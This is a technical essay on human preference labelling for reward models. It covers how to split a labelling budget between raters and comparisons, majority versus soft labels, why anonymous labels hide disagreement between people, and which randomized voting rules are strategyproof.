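- **Two-way choices.** If the model chooses from all three answers at once, it gives A 38% of the time, while a random dictatorship gives A 60% of the time.
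- **Matching questions.** If users only ever ask the A-or-B question, the trained model gives A 42% of the time and a random rater gives it 60% of the time.
- **Linear utilities.** This holds automatically when every answer has its own feature. A real model has to describe a vast number of answers with a limited set of features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees become approximate if those features leave out something people care about, or if training changes the features themselves.

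The restriction to two-way choices is probably the hardest for a chatbot to satisfy, because it chooses among an enormous number of possible texts. Even if every assumption holds, the equality is in expected benefit over all questions, so an unusually good answer to one question can offset a poor answer to another. Someone who asks only a few questions may do considerably better or worse than with a random rater.

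## How much precision one label costs

A verdict from one random rater has the right average, but any single verdict can be far from it. If a fraction p of raters prefers answer x, and the label is 1 for x and 0 for y, the label's variance (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging the labels of k independent raters divides the variance by k:

$$\text{variance of the mean of } k \text{ labels} = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

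In the 70/30 comparison, the variance is 0.21 for one rater and 0.042 for the mean of five. The typical error, the square root of the variance, falls from about 46 percentage points to about 20.

Even five raters are too few to estimate the scores precisely. When the number of raters k is large, the variance of an estimated gap between two scores is roughly 1/(kp(1 − p)). The true gap here is 0.85, and reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 476 raters on this one comparison. No developer collects that many, so most of the precision must come from combining different comparisons. Five raters also cost about five times as much as one, so a fair test holds the total number of labels fixed.

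### Spreading a fixed number of labels

Suppose a developer buys L labels and puts k raters on each comparison, which pays for L/k comparisons. The developer wants to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer the longer of two answers. Let v be the variance of the vote share between comparisons, and w the average variance between raters on the same comparison. The mean label for one comparison then has variance v + w/k around the overall average. It includes v because the comparison itself may be unusual, and extra raters can't fix that. Averaging over L/k comparisons gives

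$$\frac{v + w/k}{L/k} = \frac{kv + w}{L}$$

This is lowest at k = 1. For example, suppose 90% of raters prefer the longer answer on half the prompts, and 50% prefer it on the other half. The average is 70%, v is 0.04 and w is 0.17. With 30,000 labels the results are:

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons | Typical error of the average | Labels needed to match one rater each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.26 points | 30,000 |
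| 3 | 10,000 | 0.31 points | 41,400 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 0.35 points | 52,900 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.44 points | 81,400 |

A second rater on the same prompt partly repeats the first rater's information, while a new comparison adds both a new rater and a new prompt. How labels are spread across comparisons wouldn't matter if every comparison had the same vote share, because v would be zero. If raters always agreed, w would be zero and every label after the first on a comparison would add nothing.

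Studies of human ratings fit this pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few revealed votes predict the votes of a whole panel. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. Extra votes on the same item also reduced prediction error, but in the three datasets the second extra vote reduced it only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

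### When extra raters are worth paying for

The formula assumes that new comparisons are free. If creating one costs as much as c labels, a budget worth B labels pays for B/(c + k) comparisons, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{(v + w/k)(c + k)}{B}$$

which is lowest near k = √(cw/v). In the example above, two raters per comparison become better than one once a comparison costs about half as much as a label. If it costs as much as four labels, the best number is four. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for between ten seconds and five minutes of a rater's time. A chatbot can usually write two short answers for much less than that, so one rater is normally the better choice. The balance could change if each answer is the product of hours of work by an AI agent.

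Careless raters increase w, which raises the best k if comparisons are expensive to create. If new comparisons are free, one rater per comparison is still best for estimating an average. But identifying careless raters to discount their labels is harder with one label per comparison, because there is no second rater to compare them with. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) addresses this by training a model on the raw labels, estimating each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and then retraining the model with the labels weighted by reliability.

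They tested the method on 50,000 photographs in ten categories, with labels from 100 simulated workers. About one in five workers was always right, and the rest guessed at random. With a fixed total number of labels, the standard method for estimating reliability improved as labels per image rose from one to five. Their method did better than the standard one, and worked best with one label per image. They got the same result with 1.2 million simulated labels on a larger image collection, and with 35,000 real labels from crowd workers who had marked the objects in photographs.

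Khetan and colleagues also showed that one label per item is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. This threshold is cautious because it comes from comparing upper limits on the error, and in their experiments single labels worked better even when workers were much less accurate. But the method assumes that each item has a correct label. On a question of taste, it could lead to treating a rater with unusual preferences as a careless one.

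A small pool of raters is a more serious problem, and extra labels from the same people don't solve it. Suppose people differ in how often they prefer longer answers, typically by 20 percentage points from the average, so that the variance between people, b, is 0.04. If m randomly drawn people share the labelling equally, the variance of the estimated average includes a term of roughly b/m, however many labels each person provides. This term alone gives a typical error of 4.5 points with 20 raters and 3.2 points with 40, both more than ten times the 0.26 points in the table. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the *Skywork-Reward-V2* team had fewer than 20 annotators. Putting five of the same 20 people on every comparison would leave this error unchanged, so the developer would have to recruit more people to reduce it.

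Drawing one rater for a whole training run is the extreme case, m = 1. The typical error is then 20 points, whether that person labels 300 comparisons or 30,000. More labels average out the rater's own inconsistency, which can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 comparisons of AI answers a second time and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. If all the choices were equally clear, people would be picking their usual favourite about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After thousands of labels, a developer would know one person's usual favourites very well but not how far that person differs from everyone else. One-label sampling avoids this problem only if the labels come from many people.

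Measuring disagreement is another reason to pay for overlapping labels. With one label per comparison, the developer can observe only the total v + w, which is 0.21 in the example whatever the split between v and w. Relatively few second labels are needed to separate them. If the developer uses 2,000 of the 30,000 labels for second opinions, the variance of the estimated average rises by only about 2.5%.

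Measuring how opinion divides on each item takes far more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how best to split a budget between raters and items when testing for differences in evaluations. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. So one rater per item is a good rule for estimating averages, but it can be a poor one for evaluations that compare distributions of opinion.

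### Keeping every label or only the majority

In *How many labelers do you have*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026, first posted in 2022) asked what a developer loses by reducing several labels to a majority vote. In their model, m labelers judge each of n items. A link function, such as the logistic function σ, turns a weighted sum of an item's features into the probability that a labeler chooses one label over the other. Labelers may have different link functions, which makes some more reliable than others, but they all share the same weights.

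If the developer fits the right curve and keeps every label from m labelers per item, the variance of the estimated weights' direction falls as 1/m. With majority labels, it falls only as 1/√m. Going from one labeler to 25 would therefore cut the variance by a factor of 25 if every label is kept, but by a factor of roughly 5 with majority labels. The variance falls more slowly with majority labels because a large panel nearly always produces the same majority unless opinion is close to evenly split, so only items within about 1/√m of an even split help to locate the boundary between the two labels. Majority labels also inflate the weights by a factor that grows as √m, which makes the model overconfident.

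Majority labels become more precise than the full set of labels if the developer fits the wrong curve and has many labels per item. As the number of labels per item, m, grows, the variance with every label stops falling, while the variance with majority labels still falls as 1/√m. The error from the wrong curve is the same for every labeler on an item, so more labelers don't average it out. A majority label depends mostly on whether the vote share is above or below one half, which the exact shape of the curve doesn't affect.

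These results describe what happens when a developer adds labelers to the same n items. With a fixed budget of L labels, n is L/m. Write e for the average squared error from the wrong curve and u for the average noise in a label. The variance with every label is then proportional to

$$\frac{e + u/m}{n} = \frac{me + u}{L}$$

This has the same form as the earlier budget formula. If the curve is right, e is zero and how the developer spreads the labels makes no difference. If the curve is wrong, the variance is lowest with one label per item. Majority labels with large m are worse than one label per item, because at a fixed budget their variance grows roughly as √m. So the robustness of majority labels helps a developer who already has many labels per item, but it doesn't justify buying that many.

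Cheng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels, and on 441 of the harder CIFAR-10H images. Keeping every label gave more accurate classifications and better probabilities than using majority labels on both sets. On the full set of CIFAR-10H images there was little difference, because the labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of them. Majority labels didn't do better on either dataset, so the argument that they are robust depends on the theory.

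The assumption of shared weights excludes the kind of disagreement that matters most in preference learning, where labelers favor different options on the same item. Some labelers can make more mistakes than others, but all must favor the same option. A 70/30 split then means that each person would choose x more often than not, so the model cannot represent a population in which 70% always choose x and 30% always choose y.

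The five-rater example breaks this assumption, since three raters always choose A over B and two always choose B over A. In Cheng and colleagues' model, both methods converge to the same direction and differ only in their speed of convergence and the scale of the weights. With the five raters, training on vote shares ranks B first, while training on majority labels ranks A first. More data makes each method produce its own ranking more reliably, so calculating variance can't determine which method to use.

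### Experiments with a fixed budget

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) gave each method 12,000 labels. One version of the training data had 12,000 examples with one label each, and another had 4,000 examples, each assigned the majority label from three. They trained up to three language models on each of four tasks and averaged the scores over three runs.

| Task | 12,000 examples, one label | 4,000 examples, majority of three |
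|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive text | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 |

Single labels did better with every model on every task. On the last two tasks, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues got slightly better results by labelling 10,000 examples once and using the remaining 2,000 labels on the 1,000 examples that the model found hardest to fit. Choosing those 1,000 examples at random gave worse results than single labels throughout, so extra labels were worth collecting only where the first label looked wrong.

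The experiment's smaller dataset both had fewer examples and discarded the minority votes. A simulation in *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) can be used to estimate the two effects separately. It simulated texts that people sort into three categories and estimated how the share of each category depends on two features of the text. With 500 judgments, labelling 500 texts once each gave a typical error of 3.75 percentage points, while labelling 100 texts five times each and keeping the most popular category gave 8.24 points.

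Wang and Li warn that the two designs estimate different quantities. Keeping only the most popular category exaggerates differences between texts, so the true effects are about 1.4 times as large in the five-vote design. Dividing that design's error by 1.4 gives about 5.9 points, still well above the single-label design's 3.75. Keeping the five votes as proportions would make both designs estimate the same quantity. With variance between texts at only a thirteenth of the total in this simulation, the budget formula predicts that the five-vote design's error would then be about 4.3 points. Most of the precision lost in the five-vote design was therefore due to discarding votes, and a smaller part to labelling fewer texts.

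When a developer can't add more examples, extra labels can only go to existing ones. Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, raised the number of labels per item from 1 to 100 on three sets of about 1,500 language-reasoning questions. On one set, the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on soft labels rose from 64.7% to 74.1% with 20 labels per item, then levelled off. On another, a BERT model did best with three labels per item. Since the test labels came from the same number of votes as the training labels, part of any improvement may come from cleaner test labels.

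Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also varied the number of votes in their photograph experiment. With soft labels, increasing it from 5 to 50 per image reduced the loss from 0.586 to 0.563. Keeping five votes but training on them one at a time, rotating through them over successive passes through the data, reduced it to 0.565. Rotating the votes thus reduced the loss about as much as collecting ten times as many, although this result comes from only five runs.

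The evidence on reward models is less direct. Liu and colleagues tested exact vote shares and single labels on the same comparisons, so their result doesn't show which is better for the same number of labels. A researcher could test this with MultiPref, which has four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons, by training one reward model on a single label for every comparison and another on all four labels for a quarter of them. *ResponseRank* (2025) did use one randomly chosen label per comparison, to imitate typical RLHF data, but it studied how to learn the strength of preferences.

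More comparisons help only if their labels are about as good as the existing ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to the initial data barely improved the reward model, while adding pairs that had gone through quality checks improved it steadily.

The choice of pairs can also matter more than the number of raters on each. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known values and tried to recover those values from noisy comparisons. Their best method works in rounds and pairs items whose comparison is hardest to predict, because a comparison gives the most information about the gap between two scores when p(1 − p) is highest, at an even split. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model with randomly chosen pairs needed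 more than 17,500 to do better.

That is a much larger saving than any in the table of raters per comparison, but the simulation assumed that everyone shared one true value for each item. When people want different things, choosing pairs this way changes how often each pair appears in the data. That alone can change which answer gets the highest score, as the five-rater example showed.

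## What a single anonymous label hides

More labels make an estimate more precise, but a developer can't settle every question by buying more. Imagine two populations of raters comparing answers X and Y. In one, every rater picks X 70% of the time. In the other, 70% of raters always pick X and 30% always pick Y. If every label comes from a new, anonymous rater, both populations produce X 70% of the time, and a developer can't tell them apart however many labels they collect.

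This is a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if you could work it out from the exact probability of every possible observation. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses the term in this sense, leaving aside the practical limits of data and computing. Anonymous labels identify the vote share, but not how much of the split comes from differences between people. A developer might well want to know this, because giving everyone X suits the first population fairly well but leaves 30% of the second with an answer they would never choose.

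### Two raters, or one rater twice

A second label from a different person doesn't distinguish the two populations, because two randomly drawn raters disagree 42% of the time in both (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Collecting labels from different people on the same comparisons helps measure how much vote shares vary from one comparison to another, but it doesn't help identify the cause of each split.

The developer needs two labels from the same person to learn how much people differ from one another. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) also covers raters who have no preference but must choose anyway. If 40% of people always pick X and the other 60% flip a coin, X again gets 70% of the labels.

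| What the developer observes | Everyone picks X 70% of the time | 70% always X, 30% always Y | 40% always X, 60% flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of single labels for X | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two raters disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| One rater, asked twice, switches | 42% | 0% | 30% |
| Raters choose "no preference" if allowed | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the second and third rows measures lasting disagreement. The gap equals twice the variance, across people, in the probability of choosing X. In the second population that variance is 0.21, so the gap is 42 points. The proof assumes that raters make a fresh judgment each time. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Real raters are somewhere between the extremes, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people switched 32%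 of the time.

Measuring this for every comparison would be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues ran simulations of deciding whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the answer or ask for more information. They used 512 anonymous labels per comparison, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels with a "no preference" option. With the anonymous labels alone, the decisions were close to random. A developer who only wants the average level of lasting disagreement across a dataset could probably collect repeats for only a small sample.

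Two labels from one person are also informative when they concern different comparisons. If half of raters prefer longer answers and half prefer more formal ones, we can tell whether these are the same people only if the labels are linked by rater. Recording this link takes almost no extra work, since each rater usually judges many comparisons. But Anthropic's public data from 2022 don't include it, and Xu and colleagues are still urging developers to release individual raters' labels instead of one merged label.

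### Why anonymous labels can't give the average reward

A natural goal for a model that serves everyone is to maximise people's average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies this goal for a population of several types of people. Each type has its own reward function and chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model.

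Choices depend only on the gaps between rewards, which gives one argument for using the average. If all of one type of person's rewards rise by the same amount, a rule for combining people's rewards should still rank the answers the same way. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, and equal weights give the average. Ranking answers by how much the least satisfied type likes them, for example, fails it.

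The average can disagree with the vote share even when there are only two answers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, most people slightly prefer y, but a minority finds it offensive:

| | Answer x | Answer y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for 90% of people | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward for the other 10% | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Vote share | 44% | 56% |

The vote share for y is 0.9 × σ(0.5) + 0.1 × σ(−10.5), or 0.56, so a reward model fitted to pooled labels scores y about 0.24 higher than x. But x's average reward is 0.6 higher than y's. A second population, in which everybody's reward for y is 0.24 higher than for x, would produce the same vote share, but there y has the higher average reward. No training method that uses only anonymous labels can rank the answers correctly for both populations.

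Shirali and colleagues prove a general version. They take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original person. The average reward stays the same, but almost every label becomes a coin flip. Raising the multiplier and adding indifferent people to match brings the labels arbitrarily close to pure coin flips, whatever the original people wanted. So no method is guaranteed to beat guessing with a number of labels fixed in advance.

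The proof relies on extreme populations and on how the Bradley-Terry model represents strong feelings. In this model, a large reward gap means that a person almost never picks the other answer, so someone with a mild but perfectly steady preference would look the same as someone who cares a great deal. Linking labels to raters can therefore help recover the average reward only if reward means how consistently people choose, which may not be a good measure of how strongly they feel.

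### What linked labels repair

The smallest repair that Shirali and colleagues found uses pairs of labels from the same person. Let Δ_u be person u's reward gap between two answers and Δ̄ the average gap. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

The left-hand side is the vote share, and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. Standard training ignores the last term. To estimate the variance in it, the researchers train another model to predict the probability that the same person picks particular answers in both of two comparisons, then enter the same comparison twice. Subtracting the squared vote share from the predicted probability of picking X both times gives the variance in people's choice probabilities. This variance is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0 in the first population from the opening and 0.70 − 0.49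 = 0.21 in the second. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function gives the approximate variance of the reward gaps. Nobody has to judge the same comparison twice if the model generalises well from other pairs.

In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three types of people, direct preference optimization favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward. But the correction can fail when a few people feel very strongly. In the 90/10 example, it would move the estimated gap in favour of y only from 0.24 to about 0.28. With two labels, it is hard to distinguish someone who rejects y 95% of the time from someone who rejects it 99.99% of the time, although their reward gaps are about 3 and 9.

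The developer can recover the average reward gap exactly if someone from every type judges each comparison, all types are equally common, and training uses only unanimous verdicts. The odds of a unanimous verdict for x rather than y are the product of the individual odds, which is e raised to the sum of the reward gaps. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average gap.

This wastes a lot of labels. If ten raters represent the 90/10 population, they agree on about one comparison in 6,400, so the developer pays for about 64,000 labels to get one usable comparison. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which raters disagree. They assume that the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model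 assign. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model to each type and average the scores. This uses every label, but the developer must know each rater's type and train and store all the models.

Anonymous labels reduced accuracy only modestly in their experiment with language models. They relabelled Anthropic's 2022 data with three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. This difference overstates the advantage of unanimous labels, because the researchers kept drawing verdicts until all three types agreed, so each training label took at least three verdicts and often more. With the same number of verdicts, the anonymous method would have had at least three times as many comparisons.

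### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can also represent disagreement directly. A variance-aware reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a spread s, and treats the answer's reward as a draw from a normal distribution. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the predicted vote share is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(x) - r(y)}{\sqrt{s(x)^2 + s(y)^2}}\right)$$

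A 70/30 split could come from a small gap between means with small spreads, or from a large gap with large spreads. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every spread changes none of the predictions, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spreads are.

Their solution adds two labels, called anchors, to individual answers. One records whether the answer's reward passes a low threshold and the other whether it passes a high one, so together they sort answers into bad, normal and good. The probabilities of passing each threshold are enough to find the reward's mean and spread. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its reward has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it passes the low one 69% of the time instead, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

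Fang and colleagues took their anchors from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. These are the accuracies of 3-billion-parameter Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3:

| Training | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.7% | 63.0% |
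| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.9% | 61.4% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The spread didn't help without anchors, but all three anchored versions beat both soft and majority labels, though not in every comparison. On MultiPref, the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 80.4% on RewardBench, well above soft labels, and 58.2% on PPE-P, slightly below them.

The improvement may not come from identifying the spread. Doubling every mean and spread changes the units but not the order of the answers, so fixing the units can't by itself improve a ranking. The anchors also pass on the judgments of capable outside models, which the soft-label and majority-label versions never received. Each anchor comes from one outside score, so it contains no direct information about how people differ. Even anchors from anonymous human raters couldn't separate the two populations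 described in the opening, because the spread would combine differences between people with each person's inconsistency.

### Whether a label records a preference

All these methods assume that raters already have preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. On this view, a developer should check whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

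Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted an inconsistency when one person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

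These rates depend heavily on which cases count as similar. In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%. The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought four of them differed in ways that should affect the rating. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the differences were larger than 15 points. None of these rates measures comparisons directly, and a person's scores can shift by 15 points without changing which of two answers they prefer.

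Going by the appendix, filtering out high-inconsistency raters flips the majority harm label for 11.3% of prompts, lower than the 18.6% reported in the abstract. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 of 150 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The abstract's figure seems to add the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

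Some of those flips might have happened with any random half of the raters. Li and colleagues aimed 64% of their prompts at the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the panel can reverse a majority.

The filter also measured inconsistency differently from the 15-point rule. It divided the variance of a rater's scores within a harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected for a random set of prompts the same person rated. A low ratio means the theme largely predicts the person's scores. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious prompts within each theme could get a high ratio and count as inconsistent. Raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, but this may reflect judging by topic rather than having more genuine preferences.

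There is also evidence that the disagreement is partly systematic. Li and colleagues found that raters' traits and the interactions between those traits explained 6.9% of the variance in harm ratings. That share is small, but safety models also predicted people's ratings significantly better when the researchers adapted the models to each person, which wouldn't help if the ratings were only noise.

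Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and offering an "unsure" option. They estimate that the repeats would add 5% to 10% to the cost of labelling. Repeats would expose answers that change over time, but not differences in how raters understand the question. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting will look consistent, so the developer will have to ask what the rater meant.

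## Which voting rules with chance resist manipulation

A rater may deliberately misreport which answer they like best if doing so leads to a result they prefer. Voting theorists study under which rules for combining people's rankings this never helps. Whether a rule has this property depends largely on how many options can win and whether the rule uses chance.

In the five-rater example, three raters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Under the Borda rule, each ballot gives 2 points to its first option, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, and the option with the most points wins. B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, A gets 3 × 2 = 6 and C gets 2, so B wins. (These points are ten times the Borda scores given earlier.)

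Suppose one of the A supporters submits A over C over B. B loses a point, C gains one, and A and B tie on 6. If a coin flip settles the tie, A wins half the time instead of never. If a second A supporter does the same, A wins by 6 points to 5. Neither B supporter can undo this alone. But if both submit C over B over A, C ties with A on 6 points, which helps them because they prefer C to A.

### Rules without chance

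A rule that picks one winner from everyone's rankings is strategyproof if nobody can get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Nobody then has a reason to find out how the others will vote. The Borda rule is not strategyproof, however it breaks ties. If ties go to A, the first lie in the example gets the voter a winner they like better, and if ties go to B, the second lie does.

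Majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because a person who votes for the option they like less either changes nothing or makes that option win. A single vote between two answers therefore needs no lottery to keep people honest. The same is true if one of the options needs two thirds of the votes to win.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Any strategyproof rule without chance either has at most two possible winners or has a dictator, a person who always gets their favourite among the options that can win. Under every other rule without chance that picks a single winner from rankings, including Borda and Copeland, somebody has a reason to lie in some situation. That situation may be rare, since the theorem covers every possible set of rankings.

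### Honesty in a lottery

A rule with chance turns people's rankings into a lottery, which gives each option a probability of winning. A person's ranking doesn't determine which of two lotteries they prefer. Someone who ranks A over B over C might value the options at 10, 9 and 0, and would then prefer B for certain to an even chance of A or C. If they valued the options at 10, 1 and 0, they would prefer the even chance.

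Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, required honesty to be the best policy in both cases. By this definition, a lottery is strategyproof if no false ranking can raise a person's expected utility, for any utilities that fit their true ranking. With three options, the expected utility of someone who ranks A over B over C is

$$u(C) + [u(B) - u(C)]\,P(A \text{ or } B) + [u(A) - u(B)]\,P(A)$$

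The gaps in square brackets can be any positive size. Honesty is therefore best for all such utilities exactly when no lie can raise either P(A) or P(A or B). With more options, the condition is that no lie can raise the chance of getting the person's top choice, one of their top two, one of their top three, and so on.

A random dictatorship meets this condition. An A supporter's ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and then it alone decides the result, so the rater should put A first. Putting B first would lower A's chance from 60% to 40%. Moving B to last place, which worked under the Borda rule, has no effect because the rule ignores everything below first place.

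Besides random dictatorship, another strategyproof lottery draws two of the options at random and lets a random person choose between them. The chooser does best by naming the option they prefer. In the five-rater example, this rule gives A 40%, B 47% and C 13%, the same totals as the random rater's two-way choices earlier.

These percentages are also each option's share of the 15 Borda points. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) calls this lottery the randomized Borda rule. It removes the incentive to lie, even though it uses the same points as the ordinary Borda rule. Suppose a rater whose true order is A, B, C ranks B last, which moves one point from B to C. Under the ordinary rule, that point creates a tie between A and B. In the lottery, it moves one fifteenth of the probability from B to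 C, which the rater likes less, and A's chance stays at 40%.

Another strategyproof lottery, an example from Gibbard, draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so A wins 67% of the time and B wins 33%. This is the randomized Copeland rule, since each option's chance of winning is proportional to the number of others it beats.

| Rule | Honest ballots | One A supporter ranks B last | Strategyproof? |
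|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score | B 100% | A 50%, B 50% | No |
| One random ballot | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% | Yes |
| Random pair, random person chooses | A 40%, B 47%, C 13% | A 40%, B 40%, C 20% | Yes |
| Random pair, majority chooses | A 67%, B 33% | A 67%, B 33% | Yes |

Both random-pair lotteries can pick an option that everyone ranks below another. Randomized Borda gives C a 13% chance although all five raters prefer B, because the pair drawn is sometimes A and C, and the B supporters prefer C to A. Randomized Copeland gives C no chance in this example, but only because A narrowly beats it. If one A supporter switched to the B supporters' ranking, everyone would still prefer B to C, but C would beat A by three votes to two and win a third of the time.

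### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules, with weights that don't depend on how people vote. A rule is unilateral if only one person's ballot can affect the result, and duple if only two fixed options can ever win. In the five-rater example, random dictatorship mixes five unilateral rules, one for each rater, and randomized Copeland mixes three duple rules, one for each pair of options. Flipping a coin to choose between these two lotteries gives another strategyproof lottery.

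A unilateral rule doesn't have to be a dictatorship. For example, it could give one person's first choice a 70% chance of winning and their second choice 30%. But some unilateral and duple rules aren't strategyproof, such as one that picks a particular person's last choice, so the full theorem adds two conditions. Moving an option up a ballot must never lower its chance of winning, and swapping two neighbouring options must not change the chance of any other option. A lottery is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules that meet both conditions.

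The proof begins with the smallest possible lie, in which a person who ranks x just above y swaps them. The swap can't change the total probability of any group of the person's top options that contains both x and y or neither. If it did, either the swap or its reverse would benefit someone who cared far more about getting an option from that group than about anything else. The swap can therefore only move probability between x and y. It must not move any towards x, or people could help x by ranking it lower. Any larger lie is a series of such swaps, each of which moves probability, if at all, from an option the person likes better to one they like less.

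Gibbard then worked out what can affect how much probability a swap of x and y moves. If someone else swaps a different pair of options, that pair leaves out x or y, and the swap can't affect the chance of an option it leaves out. The first person's swap must therefore move the same amount of probability as before. So this amount can depend only on the first person's own ballot and on how the others rank x against y. Gibbard showed that it is the sum of a part that depends only on the person's own ballot and a part that depends only on how everyone ranks x against y. The first kind of part makes up the unilateral rules, and the second makes up the duple rules.

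### Why random dictatorship stands out

A lottery is unanimous if an option wins for certain whenever everyone ranks it first. With three or more options, a unanimous lottery can't include any duple rule, because everyone's first choice might be outside the rule's pair. Each unilateral rule must pick its person's first choice, because everyone else might have the same first choice and the rule uses only that person's ranking. Only dictatorships remain, so the lottery is a random dictatorship.

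Requiring efficiency, which means that an option never wins if there is another that everyone prefers, leads to the same conclusion. Gibbard credits that result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) uses induction on the number of people to extend the unanimity version to rules that choose a set of options.

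If the rule must also treat all voters equally, each ballot needs the same chance of being selected. Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that the uniform random dictatorship is therefore the only randomized rule that is strategyproof and unanimous and treats voters equally.

More rules are strategyproof if unanimity is not required. *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* (Barbera, 1979) characterises every strategyproof lottery that treats all people alike and all options alike. Each is a mixture of two kinds of rule. The first kind assigns a fixed amount of probability to each place on a ballot, with at least as much for a higher place as for a lower one. The second divides a fixed amount of probability between the two options in each pair according to how many people prefer one to the other. Random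 dictatorship is an example of the first kind, randomized Copeland is an example of the second, and randomized Borda is an example of both.

Which rule is better depends on the aim. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) found that the best strategyproof lottery draws only among dictatorships if the goal is to favour options that many people rank first, and only among majority votes between two options if the goal is to avoid options that many people rank last.

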